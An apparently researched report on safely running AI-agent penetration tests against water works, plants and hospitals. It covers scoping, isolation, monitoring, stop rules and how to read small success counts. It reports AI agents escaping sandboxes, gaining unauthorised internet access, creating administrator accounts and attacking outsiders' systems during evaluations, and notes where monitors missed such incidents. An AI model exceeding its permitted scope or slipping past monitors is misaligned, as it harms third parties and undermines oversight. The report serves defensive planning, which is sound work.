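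Mixed signals of simulation and reality are normal on an infrastructure testbed, where real controllers may run a simulated grid. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that had such mixed signals and no solution inside the scope. A scope that depends on the agent correctly judging what is real is therefore fragile. It is safer to list the permitted equipment and actions. For example, the agent may read the tank level and the set point but may change only the set point of one named pump.

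Planners should also check whether the names of invented targets match real domains. In the Irregular tests, an invented target's name matched a real domain, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website after the same kind of coincidence. An internet search beforehand would have found the match.

A written scope makes the exercise slightly less realistic. It gives the agent information about the network that an intruder would have to discover. It also rules out routes that a criminal would use, such as deceiving an engineer at a supplier, so the owner learns nothing about those routes. If the builders forget to list a machine that belongs to the exercise, an agent that follows the scope will stop there, and the stop may look like a successful defence.

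### Restricting the network

AISI thinks good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries, so the network has to enforce them as well. By default, Anthropic wants every hacking test to run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, with the access keys for that connection stored elsewhere. Someone must verify this before each test. Anthropic also recommends having the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it finds a way out. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

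Running the agent on a closed range, without internet access, reduces realism more than any other safeguard. Real attackers, both humans and criminals' AI agents, search the web and download tools. An agent on a closed range may fail because it lacks an easily downloaded program, and the system's owner may wrongly credit the defences. The organisers can load tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need.

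Isolation can fail even when downloads go through a supervised route, as it did at OpenAI, where some tests needed web pages or software packages and reached them through controlled services. Every permitted connection is part of the boundary and needs testing. OpenAI now argues that no single control is reliable enough and that each aim needs several overlapping controls that work independently. In November 2026 it repeated that isolated environments alone can't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

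How much realism an exercise loses on a closed network is an open question. In July, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks, but neither it nor AISI has published a comparison of the same model on the same range with and without access. At AISI's published prices, ten attempts with access and ten without, using Claude Opus 4.6, would cost only about $1,700. Open access would be hard to justify if the results were similar. If they differed widely, owners could use the gap to judge how much to discount an agent's failure on a closed range.

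Model providers are making part of the choice themselves. Anthropic has resumed outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, but only under the new practices. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that in October the company cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. An organiser whose scenario depends on the agent browsing the web should check that the provider will still allow it on the day.

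The owner of a live network can't close every connection, because the plant needs its links to suppliers and neighbours. So the rules have to apply to the machine that carries out the agent's commands, which should be able to reach only the listed systems.

### Watching the run

Reviewing records afterwards is a poor substitute for live monitoring. Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and after an automatic first pass Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them. An infrastructure exercise with ten attempts produces far fewer transcripts, and the white team could read them all within a few days, but by then the agent would have finished any interference with the neighbour's pumps.

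Anthropic's partners must run a monitor that compares the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic with the agreed scope. If the agent leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. Anthropic's own monitor also blocks the action before it takes effect. AISI is introducing live monitoring too, and OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

Anthropic checked whether various monitors would have caught its incidents. The new live monitors did so reliably, but a type that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. That is a good reason to use more than one kind. The live monitors' result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about. It is also little guide to how often they would stop an agent that had done nothing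 wrong.

Anthropic found that the ordinary filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, but those filters exist to block hacking, which is the red team's job. In an exercise, the monitor has to judge where the agent is attacking and whether the scope allows that action there, which is harder than recognising an attack.

If a monitor wrongly stops one permitted action in a thousand, an attack of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of ending early by mistake, and an attack of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance. Long attacks are plausible, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. If the referees count mistaken stops as wins for the defenders, the network will look safer than it is. They should count these stops separately, or have them reviewed by a person who can let the agent continue.

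### Who may stop the agent

OpenAI's record shows that an alert does little if nobody has to act on it. In late May 2026 an internal team noticed agents with unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

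OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have triggered a faster response. The people on call had to decide whether an agent's strange behaviour was bad enough to interrupt a test that was likely to produce such behaviour. A rule agreed beforehand, such as ending the run after any contact with a system outside the scope, removes the need for that judgement. Someone also needs to be responsible for the restart, since OpenAI's worst trouble came after one.

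AISI's hour from alert to containment would be a reasonable target for a human decision. But at the pace of the agent in the water treatment study, an agent could take more than 30 further steps in that time, which is too many next to a working pump. Clear breaches of scope therefore need an automatic stop. Referees can still make the decisions that require knowledge of the plant, such as whether a falling tank level is part of the scenario.

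Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it has done. AISI had to work with GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project, to remove what its agents had left there, and OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. In a water works, a PLC will keep following a changed set point after the agent stops. The stop plan should therefore specify who restores the settings and whether operators take manual control first. This makes the exercise less realistic, because at least one person in the control room has to know about it and can't be used to test fairly whether the staff would have noticed.

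### Tasks that the agent can finish

All three hacking cases involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. AISI's faulty prompts made some runs look unsolvable, OpenAI's tests included tasks that were unsolvable, and in two of Anthropic's incidents Claude couldn't reach its intended target and went looking elsewhere. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, and Anthropic asks partners to confirm that a solution exists. This takes little effort on a cyber range, where a person or a script can complete the intended route once before the agents start.

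Checking beforehand that a range has a way in also makes the exercise somewhat less realistic. Such a range is easier to attack than a well-defended network, and the agent may search harder if it knows that a solution exists. On a live network, the check is impossible. The owner has commissioned the exercise to find out whether there is a way in, and if the defences are good, there isn't one. The better the plant's security, the more the exercise resembles the impossible tasks that led agents to look elsewhere for a solution.

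OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks without a safe exit as one explanation for the incident. In Anthropic's fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent on a live network should therefore be able to finish by reporting that it found no route within the scope, and its instructions should treat that report as a valid result.

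An agent that can quit whenever it likes may be a weaker adversary, because it may give up after an hour on a network that a patient criminal would have entered in a week. Anthropic notes that hacking tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, which an owner also wants from a simulated intruder. Referees can at least record how much of its token budget the agent had used when it gave up, since "no route found" after 2% of the budget is very weak evidence that the plant is secure.

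## Deciding whether to test live plants and hospitals

An agent can stay within its scope and still stop a pump, because some industrial equipment fails when it receives ordinary network traffic. The owner of a working plant or hospital therefore has to decide whether an agent should test the live equipment, and what other methods might provide the same information.

### How ordinary tests break industrial equipment

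The programmable logic controller (PLC) that operates a pump at a water works may have one small processor, which both runs the control program and answers messages from the network. A security scan sends messages to every device it can reach to find out what the device is and what software it runs. An office server handles these messages easily, but an older PLC may run out of processing capacity, or may fault when it receives a message its designers never planned for. Its control program then stops, and nothing adjusts the pump as the tank empties.

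Samanis, Gardiner and Rashid (2022) warn in *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* that scanning can put a controller into stop mode. They checked the developers' documentation for 28 scanning tools and found nothing about what the tools might do to live devices.

Restarting a controller is a minor matter on a testbed, but NIST considers it usually unacceptable in a working plant, because many processes run continuously and operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. The controller may also be in a pumping station a long drive away. Industrial components typically stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, so a plant is likely to contain devices with little spare computing capacity. A supplier may also stop supporting a system if the owner installs outside software without its agreement. An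 attack tool such as Caldera could lead to this loss of support because it puts small programs on its targets.

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes three tests that went wrong. During a check of which devices were connected to a network, a nine-foot robotic arm that had been on standby swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room was luckily out of reach. A similar check, for an inventory, froze a system in a microchip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In the third case, a gas utility hired a security firm to test its office network, and the testers strayed into a part connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

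Duggan gives no dates or company names, and most of that equipment is probably gone. But in 2017 Sandia still warned testers in its *Guide for Cyber Assessment of Industrial Control Systems Field Devices* that common test procedures can have unsafe effects on a device or the process it controls, and Samanis and colleagues gave their warning about scanning in 2022. Sabin notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026) that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential operations.

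The gas case is the most relevant to an exercise with an AI agent. Limiting the test to the office network protects the plant only if the two networks are separate. Infrastructure exercises often test that separation, so the owner can't also rely on it to keep the agent out. NIST asks for extra care to keep tests on neighbouring networks from spreading into the plant. That is harder with an agent that chooses its own next step and may take several at once. One agent system described below ran up to eight helper agents in parallel, which saves time on an office network but could overload an old controller.

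### Hospitals

Medical devices can fail in the same way while connected to a patient. An infusion pump delivers a drug at a set rate. Lu and colleagues (2025), whose abstract appears in IVTEAM's *Infusion pump cybersecurity issues*, changed how an open-source syringe pump worked by flooding it with network traffic, which could give a patient too much or too little medicine. Pumps from large manufacturers may cope better, but testing them on a ward could harm patients.

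Successful attacks can also cause less obvious harm. Researchers from Independent Security Evaluators made patient monitors display false readings during a study of 12 healthcare facilities, according to The Register's *Patient monitors altered, drug dispensary popped in colossal hospital hack* (2016). An agent that demonstrated the same weakness on a monitor in use might lead a doctor to treat a problem that the patient didn't have. NIST's draft guide on wireless infusion pumps lists changed doses and interference with the pump as threats.

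A hospital may also not know exactly where its devices are. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, notes that a large hospital can have thousands of infusion pumps. An inventory that long almost certainly contains mistakes, so an agent with permission to test "office computers only" might still find a pump at one of the addresses it tests. Rapid7 (2019), a security vendor, described how a hospital could include medical devices in its routine security checks while preparing for mistakes.

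An agent can harm a patient without touching a medical device. In June 2024 a ransomware attack disrupted Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, and King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the factors in a patient's death. The attack hit laboratory IT, which an exercise planner might classify as ordinary office equipment. An accidental outage during an exercise would probably be much shorter, but it could still delay an urgent result.

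Hospitals never close, so they have fewer opportunities than a factory to shut everything down for a test. But a hospital with thousands of pumps can take one out of use and test it in a workshop, while a small water works may own only one controller of a particular type.

### What agents have done on real networks and equipment

There appears to be no public record of an authorised attack by an AI agent on a working plant or hospital. The closest study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), took place on a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professional testers $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. They gave the same job to six existing agent set-ups and two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built themselves.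 In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent hands tasks to helper agents, and another component checks each finding before submitting it.

Each finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4 and ahead of another with 90.0. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. A single serious flaw could have swapped second and third place, but the result doesn't depend entirely on the scoring formula, because this version also came second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone.

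The version of Lin and colleagues' agent that came second cost $59 an hour, $1 less than the average American penetration tester earns. Their summary mentions the second place and a cost of $18 an hour, but the $18 version came seventh, and only six of its 11 findings were valid.

Supervision may cost more than the models. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. At $60 an hour, two people watching a 16-hour run would cost $1,920, about twice the $944 in model costs for the version that placed second.

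The watchers could end a run by stopping the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. They saw no agent leave its scope or do anything unsafe. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three of the eight agent set-ups refused the task or got stuck early and found nothing. An agent that strayed in 21% of its runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests, would still complete the other five runs without straying about 31% of the time (0.79^5).

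An infrastructure owner also shouldn't copy the scoring. Testers got full marks for the difficulty of an exploit if they carried it out, and lost a fifth of those marks if they only confirmed the flaw. This rewards skill on a university network, but in a plant it would encourage testers to take the step most likely to stop a pump.

The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones would probably find more flaws. Older or cheaper agents may still have trouble with graphical screens, however. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical screen, and ARTEMIS missed it without hints from the researchers. Plant operators also use graphical screens, so a failed attack by such an agent would be weak evidence that those screens are secure.

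AISI avoided its live system altogether when it tested its own cloud platform, as it reported in July 2026 in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Over two weeks, staff ran several models against a staging copy, a separate duplicate that contained no real data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access. Staff used three methods:

- A model read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws.
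- An agent attacked the copy by itself.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

The autonomous agent and the supervised model both found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. The supervised model made this main discovery even though its every action needed approval, which is relevant to anyone considering the same rule in a plant.

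One model found the chain for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. Neither figure includes staff costs. Reading the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to work out which reports were wrong or exaggerated.

The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one recognised some of it as abnormal. A good copy can therefore test detection software, but it can't test whether tired staff on a night shift will read the alerts.

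AISI's approach worked because its platform is largely defined in code, which lets staff build a close copy. No water works has code that could recreate its cables, its valves and 20 years of contractors' repairs.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that agents have also moved physical equipment in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. A smaller trial from September 2026 is more useful for judging the risk of damage. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack to another model of PLC made by WAGO. After they had a working attack, Claude tried to extend it and "bricked" the controller, meaning that the device stopped working altogether.

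The device was lost even though, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the researchers had been guiding the model. That loss was tolerable on a laboratory bench. In a water works, stopping the agent and restoring the old settings wouldn't have helped, and the pump would have had no controller until someone fitted a new one. One case can't show how often this happens, and Forescout sells security products, but the case is a good reason to keep agents away from any controller that the owner couldn't replace the same day.

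### Safer ways to get part of the answer

Published guidance offers several alternatives to a full live attack. The table lists them roughly from the least risky to the most.

| Option | What the agent touches | What the owner can learn | What the owner misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | Recorded traffic and documents | Which devices communicate, and their known flaws | Silent devices, and whether a flaw is exploitable |
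| Planning against a model of the network | A description of the plant | Possible routes to the pumps | Anything absent from the description |
| Spare or offline unit | A device that controls nothing | How that device fails | How the process and the wider network react |
| Maintenance window | Real equipment with the process stopped | Real settings and forgotten connections | The running process and the normal shift |
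| Live test with human approval | Real equipment in use | Whether an intruder could get in | Most physical damage, which testers have to avoid causing |

Passive observation adds no traffic to the network, but it reveals only devices that are communicating at the time, as Samanis and colleagues note. Duggan suggests filling the gaps by reading the records kept by network equipment and physically tracing the cables. NIST also suggests comparing an inventory of the plant with published lists of known vulnerabilities. An AI model could do much of that comparison without connecting to the plant.

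An agent can then plan attacks using the inventory as a model of the network. Some AI models are already good at this, and Sabin reported that three of the ten in a study by the security firm Frenos built attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Such a plan is only a hypothesis, so an engineer still has to walk to the cabinet and check whether the connection it relies on exists.

An agent can try things on a spare unit that nobody would permit on the working one. Duggan argued that owners should use test equipment to look for programming flaws in controllers, because those flaws can make a device fail. Idaho National Laboratory's *Equipment Assessment Guide* (2026) covers inspecting individual devices used in power grids. The spare needs the same software version and settings as the working unit, or the results may not apply.

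NIST recommends scheduling tests for planned outages whenever possible, and taking the equipment offline if necessary. Time is the main difficulty. One stage of Forescout's work on a single controller took eight and a half hours, and each ARTEMIS run lasted 16 hours, so an overnight shutdown may be too short for a wide search. Engineers also need time afterwards to confirm that none of the agent's changes remain before they restart the process. Some PLCs have a physical key switch that prevents changes to the control program, and NIST advises leaving it in a running mode and removing the key. This would also be sensible during any live test, although it may not stop an agent from changing a set point.

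For a live test, the person approving each action needs to understand the plant. A security specialist can judge what a command will do to a server, but may not know that closing a certain valve will starve a pump. NIST wants assessors to have OT experience and understand the facility's safety risks. It also recommends independent testers, but dropped them from its baseline requirements for high-impact plants because people with the right skills may be impossible to find. An AI agent doesn't solve that problem, since somebody still has to approve its actions. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that use AI to look for vulnerabilities to limit what the AI can do and access, partly to avoid disrupting their own systems.

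### When a live test is worth the risk

The best argument for live testing remains that a copy omits flaws nobody knew about. Lin and colleagues' study supports this. The university checked its machines for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules about updates, yet all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw. Together they found 49 different valid flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed. A copy built from the university's records would probably have lacked many of them, because the records described how the machines were supposed to be set up.

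A live test can also show whether the defenders notice an attack. CISA's red teams fully compromised two infrastructure organisations, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). One isolated the affected computers within minutes, but the other never detected the breach.

Supporters of live testing can also argue that criminals may attack at any time, so if a burst of traffic can stop the pump, it is better for the utility to find out on a weekday afternoon with its engineers standing by. This argument is more persuasive for the network as a whole than for a single controller, because testing a spare would reveal the same weakness without interrupting the water supply.

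The evidence against live testing is mostly about controllers and medical devices, while the evidence for it comes mainly from networks of ordinary computers. An owner can therefore reasonably split the exercise. The agent attacks the real office network and stops at the boundary with the plant, and engineers test the machinery behind it on spare units and during planned outages. Before the test, they have to check the boundary themselves, or disconnect the plant from the office network if it can run without the connection, so that they don't repeat the gas utility's mistake. They also need consent from the owner of every system the agent might reach.

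Deciding what to test live is harder for a hospital because patient care depends on so much of the office network. The live test should exclude laboratory systems and patient records, even though they run on ordinary computers. That leaves a much smaller live test, perhaps of email and administrative systems, and the hospital would have to use copies to test the rest.

Even a successful live test may reveal less than the owner hoped. Live tests need supervision, because AISI's agents acted against real people when nobody was watching closely enough, but supervision changes the test conditions. At the university, IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The study is therefore good evidence about the network's flaws but almost none about whether the university would have caught the agents.

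Duggan insists that the plant's operators know about any test and that, where manual control is possible, people who can exercise it are present. These requirements are a good way to judge whether a utility is ready. In summer 2026, suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water utilities in 12 American states and left some operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods. A test that accidentally froze operators' screens could cause similar problems at a utility whose staff had forgotten how to run the pumps by hand. Such a utility should practise manual operation before it lets an agent test the plant.

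## Counting successes against simulated industrial systems

There appears to be no public record of an authorised AI attack on a working plant, so the evidence about what agents can do to industrial systems comes from simulations and laboratories. News reports usually give the results as percentages, which makes them look easier to compare than they are. One team counted a written plan as a success, while another counted making a piece of equipment move. Some of the best-known figures also rest on ten attempts.

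### AISI's two ranges

AISI has published the most useful counts. It is a government body with nothing to sell, but it relies on AI companies for early access to their models. In the first half of 2026, its results came from two cyber ranges, neither of which had defenders. AISI describes the ranges as simulated networks in which experts have arranged the weaknesses into a chain, so the agent always has a way through.

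The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network. The agent starts with access to the network and, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, and parts of it run through ordinary IT.

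Early in 2026, no model could finish either range, The Last Ones or Cooling Tower. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts but couldn't complete Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

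So if an infrastructure owner had written in April that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial systems, that claim would have been out of date within weeks, even though the product's name hadn't changed. A report on an exercise should therefore record the exact model version and the date.

AISI cautioned that the April failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck on the IT sections of the range. If ten runs all stop in the office network, the owner learns nothing about the machinery behind it.

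The later score has the same ambiguity. If only three runs got past the IT sections, the agent completed the industrial part every time it got there, but if all ten did, it failed there seven times. Interpreting such a score requires knowing how many runs reached the industrial part as well as how many finished.

### Zero Energy, which isn't an energy company

Despite its name, AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network rather than infrastructure. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate parts for corporate, management and research computers. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route, so its builders couldn't be sure that a way through existed.

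AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth.

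Excluding that twelfth run is reasonable if the agent did not contribute to the problem. Counting it as a failure would lower the score from 100% to 92%. In an infrastructure exercise, though, the agent may crash the system it is attacking, and referees who discard every crashed run may lose the result the owner most needs.

The range was somewhat easier than AISI intended. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than planned, and that some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. Automated security software was running, but nobody responded to its alerts. The models' safeguards were also off.

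Zero Energy contains no controllers or pumps, so results on it are not evidence that these models can attack a plant. They are relevant because the IT portion of Cooling Tower stopped Mythos Preview in April. A model that can get through a hardened office network will probably reach the industrial part of a range more often, so scores will start to measure how well it handles that part.

### Plans, commands and moving parts

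The largest study of industrial targets tested only planning. Frenos, which sells security products, gave ten AI models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a particular objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which required a complete attack plan.

Besides the three models that succeeded about 90% of the time, Sabin reported scores for five others. Three that Frenos considered frontier models scored between 17.9% and 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, and the strongest American one scored 5.2%. Sabin gave no scores for the remaining two, which were presumably weaker open-weight models, so the lowest score was probably below 5.2%.

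Surprisingly, three frontier models did worse than a model anyone can download. They may have refused to produce some plans, and refusals would look like failures unless the researchers separated the two. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check. The researchers also used a fairly simple scaffold, and Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas thought a more capable one could have improved the results.

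Researchers score a written plan by comparing it with what they believe would work. When an agent carries out the attack, the score depends less on their judgement, because the agent either obtains the data or doesn't. But success is much harder to achieve, because every step has to work. If a plan has seven steps and each has an 85% chance of working, the whole plan works only 32% of the time (0.85^7). A model could therefore write sound plans nine times out of ten and still finish an attack about as rarely as Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower.

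With a physical device, the equipment also has to respond. Booz Allen tested this in its laboratory and published the results in October 2026. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, and its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of operational technology and three laboratories for it. It has also released a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

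Townsend reported that AI models met every objective in eight laboratory scenarios. The systems were new to the models, which adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. They reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, starting from a compromise at the network's perimeter.

That time is easy to misquote. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reported that AI breached the control networks and manipulated equipment in just over 16 minutes, whereas Townsend's time ends on arrival, before the last stage of the attack. A utility planning its response would have some time to disconnect the plant if the attacker had only arrived after 16 minutes, but none if a valve were already moving.

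"Every objective in eight scenarios" is also a count of scenarios, which is weak evidence of how often a single attempt works. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its attempts and gets ten tries at each scenario will meet any one objective about 97% of the time and all eight about 80% of the time. Eight out of eight would be much stronger evidence of a high success rate if the models had only one try at each.

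An agent can move equipment without disrupting a service. Closing a valve counts as a success in a laboratory, but in a water works an operator might reopen it before the tank runs low.

Forescout's trial on a real controller, which cost hundreds of dollars (Kovacs, 2026, *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*), shows how much the score can depend on the definition of success. Claude helped to get the attack working but then left the device unusable. The trial succeeded if the aim was to run the attack on the new device, but failed at the end if the aim was to control a pump through that device. If the aim was sabotage, disabling the controller might itself have counted as a success. Referees need to choose the definition before the run, because afterwards each side can pick the one it prefers.

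The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory funded its own water treatment trial. PNNL (2026) reported a time rather than a count of successes, so the trial doesn't fit on this scale.

### How much ten attempts can show

Suppose an agent attacks a simulated waterworks ten times and reaches the pump three times. Its observed success rate is 30%, but its true rate, measured over thousands of attempts, could be quite different. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval.

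One way to find the 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is to look for the true success rates at which a count that high or that low would be rare. If the true rate were about 7%, an agent would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time. If it were about 65%, the agent would succeed three or fewer times about equally rarely. The interval is therefore about 7% to 65%, so the result is compatible with an attack that seldom works and with one that usually does.

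If none of the ten attempts succeeds, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is zero. The upper end is the success rate p at which ten straight failures would happen 2.5% of the time, so (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 and p is about 31%. An owner whose defences stopped all ten attempts can't rule out that nearly one in three would get through.

The table applies the same method to the main results.

| Test | Who ran it, and what they sell | What counted as success | Successes | 95% interval |
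|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, later Mythos Preview | AISI, nothing | All 7 steps | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, first Mythos Preview | AISI, nothing | All 32 steps | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, later Mythos Preview | AISI, nothing | All 32 steps | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI, nothing | Control of the research systems | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
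| Planning, each of the best three models | Frenos, security products | A complete attack plan | About 90% of some 250 | 86% to 93% |
| Planning, best American open-weight model | Frenos, security products | A complete attack plan | 5.2% of some 250 | 3% to 9% |
| Laboratory with physical equipment | Booz Allen, security services and a defence product | The scenario's objective | 8 of 8 scenarios | No rate per attempt |

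The figure of 250 assumes that Frenos divided its 2,520 attempts evenly among the ten models. The Frenos intervals are by far the narrowest, but they describe the easiest of these achievements. All of the intervals reflect only chance variation between repeated runs on the same targets with the same setup, so they don't show whether a model would do as well against a different plant.

Comparing two small counts is harder still. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times, and the later version completed it six times. If both versions truly succeeded about 45% of the time, a gap of three or more would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone don't establish an improvement. The improvement is probably real, though, because the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one couldn't.

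An owner who fixes something and repeats the exercise needs enough runs to tell whether the fix worked. Suppose it halves the agent's success rate from 60% to 30%. The owner would need roughly 40 runs before the fix and 40 after for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With ten before and ten after, chance could easily hide the effect of a useful repair, and it could also make a useless one look effective.

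Sometimes the owner only wants to know whether an attack is possible at all. One clear success settles that, but repeated failures don't prove the attack is impossible. An attack that works one time in ten will fail in all of ten runs about 35% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, the owner needs at least 29 runs, because the chance that all n runs fail is 0.9^n, which is about 0.052 for 28 runs and 0.047 for 29.

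| True success rate | Chance that ten runs all fail | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Twenty-nine runs are manageable on a cyber range, but a testbed with one model plant can only do them one at a time. If each run lasted 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 29 runs would take nearly 19 days without a break, and someone would have to reset the equipment 28 times.

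These calculations treat the runs as independent, which they may not be. If a mistake in the simulated controller blocks the agent every time, a hundred runs will all fail for the same reason, and the interval will be misleadingly narrow. Reading the records of a few failed runs protects against this better than adding more runs.

### Token budgets and partial credit

A run that exceeds its token budget counts as a failure, even if it would have succeeded with more tokens. AISI's clearest example comes from a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, on which it normally allows 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

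An attack on a whole range can take far more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, according to Zorz, so at least six of its 12 successful runs needed that many or more. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at most six would have succeeded instead of all 12.

A time limit can also change the success rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%, but their median runs took 42.6 and 15.4 hours respectively. In an exercise that ended after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed most of its runs. For a blue team, the time may matter more than the score, because it is roughly how long they have to notice the intruder.

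Charts that compare models can also combine runs with different token budgets. In AISI's April results for The Last Ones, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three older models each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and only five that went on to 100 million, and GPT-4o never got more than 10 million. An older model's weak score may partly reflect a smaller token budget, and the later part of its curve may depend on five runs.

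Counting only complete attacks ignores most of what happens in a failed run, so researchers also give credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones and scores each run by the milestones it reaches. AISI reports the average number of steps completed. On that measure, a run that ends at step 31 counts for almost as much as one that steals the data, which may suit a researcher tracking progress, but the database's owner would see the two outcomes as very different.

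An average also doesn't show how a model's success was spread across its runs. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, which accounts for 96 of its total of about 220. The other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. Most of the gap therefore came from the three complete runs, though a chart of averages alone would suggest that the newer model was consistently better.

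Steps differ in difficulty too. The later Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack, The Last Ones, twice as often as the seven-step one, Cooling Tower. If all the steps within a range were equally hard, its success rate per step would be about 98% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower. Completing half the steps therefore means something different on each range.

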